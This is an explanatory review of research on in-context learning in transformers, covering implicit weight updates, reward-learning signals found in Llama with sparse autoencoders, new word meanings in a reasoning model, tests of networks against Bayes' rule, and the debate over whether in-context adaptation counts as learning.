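Gradient descent and Bayes' rule can be compatible explanations. Bayes' rule determines which prediction the evidence supports, and gradient descent is one way to approximate that prediction. For example, if the coefficients of a linear rule are likely to be small, the best prediction uses coefficients closer to zero than those that fit the noisy examples exactly. Taking only a few gradient steps from zero has a similar effect.

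### Context as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result that also applies to standard attention. They ask how the feed-forward network's weights would have to change for the block to give the same output without the context.

Take a single neuron with weights W = (2, 1). Without the context, attention passes it the vector a = (1, 0), and it computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. With the context, attention passes it a′ = (1, 2), and it computes 4. A neuron with weights (4, 1) would also compute 4 from the original vector, so the context has the same effect as adding (2, 0) to the weights. In general, the smallest change that does this is

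ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. The formula needs a to be different from zero. ΔW is a matrix of rank one, which means that a single column and a single row determine all of its entries.

Dherin and colleagues call the weight update ΔW implicit because the network never computes it. The network's weights stay fixed, but its computation gives the same result as one with changed weights. In a ten-layer transformer, the two results agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a block like those in Google's Gemma models.

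The equivalence is exact, but it explains little about learning because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that can't learn anything from its context. Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of each additional token as a step of gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of changes can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit. For linear attention with suitable weights, they recover the ordinary gradient step on the examples.

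Their experiments are better evidence that the updates can be useful. They gave a trained transformer examples of a linear rule and separately fine-tuned its weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error in similar ways, and the implicit and explicit weight changes pointed in similar directions. But this was again a network trained on linear regression, not a language model.

### Earlier attempts with scores

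A bandit's record gives rewards instead of correct outputs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, adapt the gradient argument to this case. Their model sees several of its own answers to one question, each with a score, and has to write a better one. Let y_i now be the vector for answer i, r_i its score, and h the vector from which the model will produce its next answer. With suitable weights, a linear attention layer computes

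h + (η/N) Σ_i r_i y_i.

This moves h towards earlier answers in proportion to their scores. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, similarly updates a model's weights to make each answer more likely in proportion to its reward.

The two match exactly only if the network has one linear attention layer and a very simple output layer, and the average is subtracted from the scores. The subtraction matters because, with raw scores of 80 and 20, the update moves h towards both answers. Subtracting the average of 50 changes the scores to 30 and −30, so h moves away from the worse answer.

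Prompts usually show raw scores, and softmax makes every weight positive, so in the softmax version of this construction a bad answer always moves the output toward itself. That would fit Kwon and colleagues' finding that a model copied even its worst earlier attempts, though nobody has shown that this mechanism was the cause.

Kaneko and Baldwin also tested real language models, using eight scored outputs per prompt. They measured how much the scored examples changed the probability of each output. The rank correlation between an output's score and this change was 0.71 for Llama 3 70B on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and 0.74 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. For Qwen3-4B, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.52. With shuffled scores, all the correlations were close to zero.

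However, the prompts listed the outputs from worst to best, so the highest scores were always last. Kwon and colleagues found that placing an attempt last made a model copy it far more often. A model that simply favoured late outputs would show a strong correlation with the real scores and none with shuffled ones, so the shuffling may not rule this out. In a better test, erasing the model's internal representation of the scores in the later layers sharply reduced the correlation. This suggests that the models use the scores, but not necessarily in the way the formula describes.

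### Signals of surprise in Llama

If a model learns from rewards, its activations might contain the quantities that learning algorithms use. One of these is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what an agent expected and what it got:

δ = r + γ · max_a Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If an agent expects 5 points from an action, receives 2 and reaches a state from which it expects 6 more, then with γ = 1 the error in its estimate is 2 + 6 − 5 = 3. The Q-learning algorithm adds a fraction of this error to the old estimate. A bandit has no next state, so the error is the reward minus the expected reward.

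Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this error in Llama 3 70B. The model played a game with two left-or-right choices. The first earned nothing but determined which rewards the second could bring. Each of 100 runs had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven. The 70B model did much better than chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8B version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the 70B model's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards, and much better than one based on repeating frequent actions.

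The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into a few active features, ideally with one meaning each. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. It jumped when a reward or a new state was unexpected. Because the researchers picked the best match from many features, the correlation alone is modest evidence. But when they set this feature to zero, Llama played significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Setting the feature least related to the error to zero didn't make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

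In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. It predicted the same moves less accurately when the prompt contained random rewards, so it was using the rewards and not just continuing a pattern of moves. Removing four error-like features made its predictions worse, while removing unrelated features had little effect.

These interventions make it likely that Llama uses a signal of surprise when it learns from rewards. They don't show that it runs Q-learning, since other methods also compare expectations with results. Similar signals appeared when Llama learned, without any rewards, which words tended to follow one another in a random sequence. A general mechanism for predicting text may therefore also handle rewards.

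*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning. After each paragraph of a solution, it estimates the model's chance of reaching the right answer by having the model finish the solution many times. It then identifies a small group of neurons whose activity reflects how much that chance has just risen or fallen.

### New meanings for old words

A model that plans in Mystery Blocksworld has to learn that "attack" means picking up a block. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They gave it 300 four-block puzzles with the ordinary names and with 15 sets of replacement names. It solved 96% with the ordinary names but only 5% to 47% with the replacements, depending on the set. It did worst when the new names suggested a coherent story, such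 as planting and harvesting.

The researchers averaged the activations for each action's name at different points in the model's reasoning. The resulting vectors for "attack" and for the same action's names in other sets of names grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning. By then the model had typically moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. Vectors for different actions grew further apart.

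To find out whether this helps, the researchers took vectors from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the activations early in the model's reasoning on other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names. Vectors averaged over all the sets worked best, which suggests they represent what an action does and not just one of its names. However, random vectors also helped when added to the early layers, probably because they disrupted the words' usual meanings. The evidence for useful new meanings therefore comes mainly from the later layers, where the real vectors did better than random ones.

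QwQ's base model, which lacks the reasoning training, formed similar vectors when it was given QwQ's reasoning. So the ability to give words new meanings in context doesn't seem to come from reasoning training, which instead teaches the model to write the long text in which words can take on those meanings.

When the names were random strings, however, QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings directly, using about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000. This is close to the task recognition that Xie and colleagues describe. With the misleading words, the model never mentioned Blocksworld and formed the new meanings gradually. A fixed network can apparently both recognise a familiar task and form new meanings, at least in this model and this kind of puzzle.

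### Testing networks against Bayes' rule

In theory, an ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) matches Thompson sampling, choosing each arm with the probability that it is the best. Chen and colleagues tested whether real DPTs behave this way by checking two conditions that any Thompson sampler must meet.

If each button has a fixed chance of giving a reward, reordering the results changes nothing. A win followed by a loss on the blue button is the same evidence as a loss followed by a win. Only the number of presses and the total reward for each button matter.

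The other is that new results don't change an agent's beliefs on average. If an agent considers all reward probabilities equally likely for an untried button, it estimates a 1/2 chance of a reward. After one press, its estimate rises to 2/3 if the button gives a reward and falls to 1/3 if not, so the average is still 1/2. A Thompson sampler's probability of choosing a given button also stays the same on average over later rounds. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

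To test the effect of order, Chen and colleagues took records from 5,000 bandits, sorted each record from lowest reward to highest, and compared the network's choice probabilities before and after. They also changed individual rewards while keeping each button's total the same. When rewards could only be 0 or 1, the only change they could make was to reorder them. DPT failed every test, on three kinds of bandit and with records of 25 to 500 rounds.

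Testing for drift requires a network that can generate future rewards, but DPT predicts only actions. The researchers therefore built two versions that predict both. Starting from a fixed record, each version generated thousands of continuations from its own predictions, and the researchers checked whether its choice probabilities stayed the same on average. One version failed this check every time, and the other failed in all but two settings.

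The version with the two exceptions was trained to predict the next action and reward in expert records, such as those of Thompson sampling. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, its regret was very close to that of Thompson sampling. So a network can choose almost as well as a Bayesian method without updating probabilities the way that method does. The probability that it chooses blue is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability that blue is the best button.

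Chen and colleagues rebuilt the network so that order could not affect it, but it still drifted and still failed when they replaced the rewards. Sensitivity to order therefore isn't the main cause of these problems.

The p-values are extremely small, many of them below 10⁻³⁰⁰, partly because there were 5,000 samples. With that many, even a slight systematic difference is easy to detect, so the p-values don't measure how far the networks are from Bayes' rule. The order of results could also affect a Bayesian agent if its prior allowed payouts to change over time, since recent results would then be more informative. But payouts were fixed throughout these networks' training, which gave them no basis for favoring recent results.

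General-purpose models have failed a similar test. Chen and colleagues based their test on a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral violated the martingale condition. Akke and colleagues' laboratory experiments suggest the same of more recent models, whose beliefs tended to swing back after moving too far. Bayes' rule is therefore best seen as a rough description of in-context learning rather than the procedure the network follows.

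### Whether this counts as learning

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that language models learn from experience. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the models have no real expectations about the world: "They will not be surprised by what happens next." In his view, learning means predicting what will happen, observing the result and adjusting. Patel replied that models do adjust within their context, for instance when they abandon a wrong approach halfway through a mathematics problem and start again.

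On this narrow point the evidence favours Patel, because what happens during a task changes how the models behave. Llama has a feature that responds to unexpected rewards, and the model plays worse without it. GPT-5-mini can use rewards it can't have seen in training to pick the best of five buttons.

Sutton's stronger point is that such changes don't last. A model with fixed weights starts again when the context is gone, whereas a person who learns a new job keeps the skill. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can't learn everything about it in advance and has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether a context and saved notes can hold enough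 of what an agent finds out. The ARC-AGI-3 games show that they can for a small closed world, but Sutton's argument is about a world far more complex than the agent.

Others accept that a temporary change can be learning but doubt that it generalises. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) uses a definition from learning theory under which a system learns if its error stays low on new cases, even when these come from a different distribution than the examples. How the system stores what it has learned does not matter. In-context learning can therefore count as learning, and experiments are needed to determine how well it works.

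De Wynter tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. Accuracy kept improving up to 50 or 100 examples. With that many examples, instructions made of random words worked about as well as sensible ones, so the models were working out the task from the examples. But accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On half the tasks, simple methods such as decision trees did better than the models' average. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, though not a robust one.

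De Wynter's definition of learning is stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which tests a learner on the same distribution that its examples came from. Many ordinary machine learning methods would not meet it. The study left out reasoning models, and the four models it tested are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's results on later levels of unfamiliar games, which combine rules from earlier levels, suggest that newer models can generalize what they learn in context further than those four did.

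A context's temporary effect can also be approximated by a lasting change to the weights. The weight change that Dherin and colleagues calculate depends on the current token, so no single change reproduces the effect exactly. But they averaged the changes over up to 100 inputs, applied the average permanently, and removed the context. The more inputs they averaged, the closer the network's answers to new inputs came to those it gave with the context in place. They tested this only on a one-layer transformer with linear rules, and it required a separate calculation that a model in ordinary use doesn't perform.
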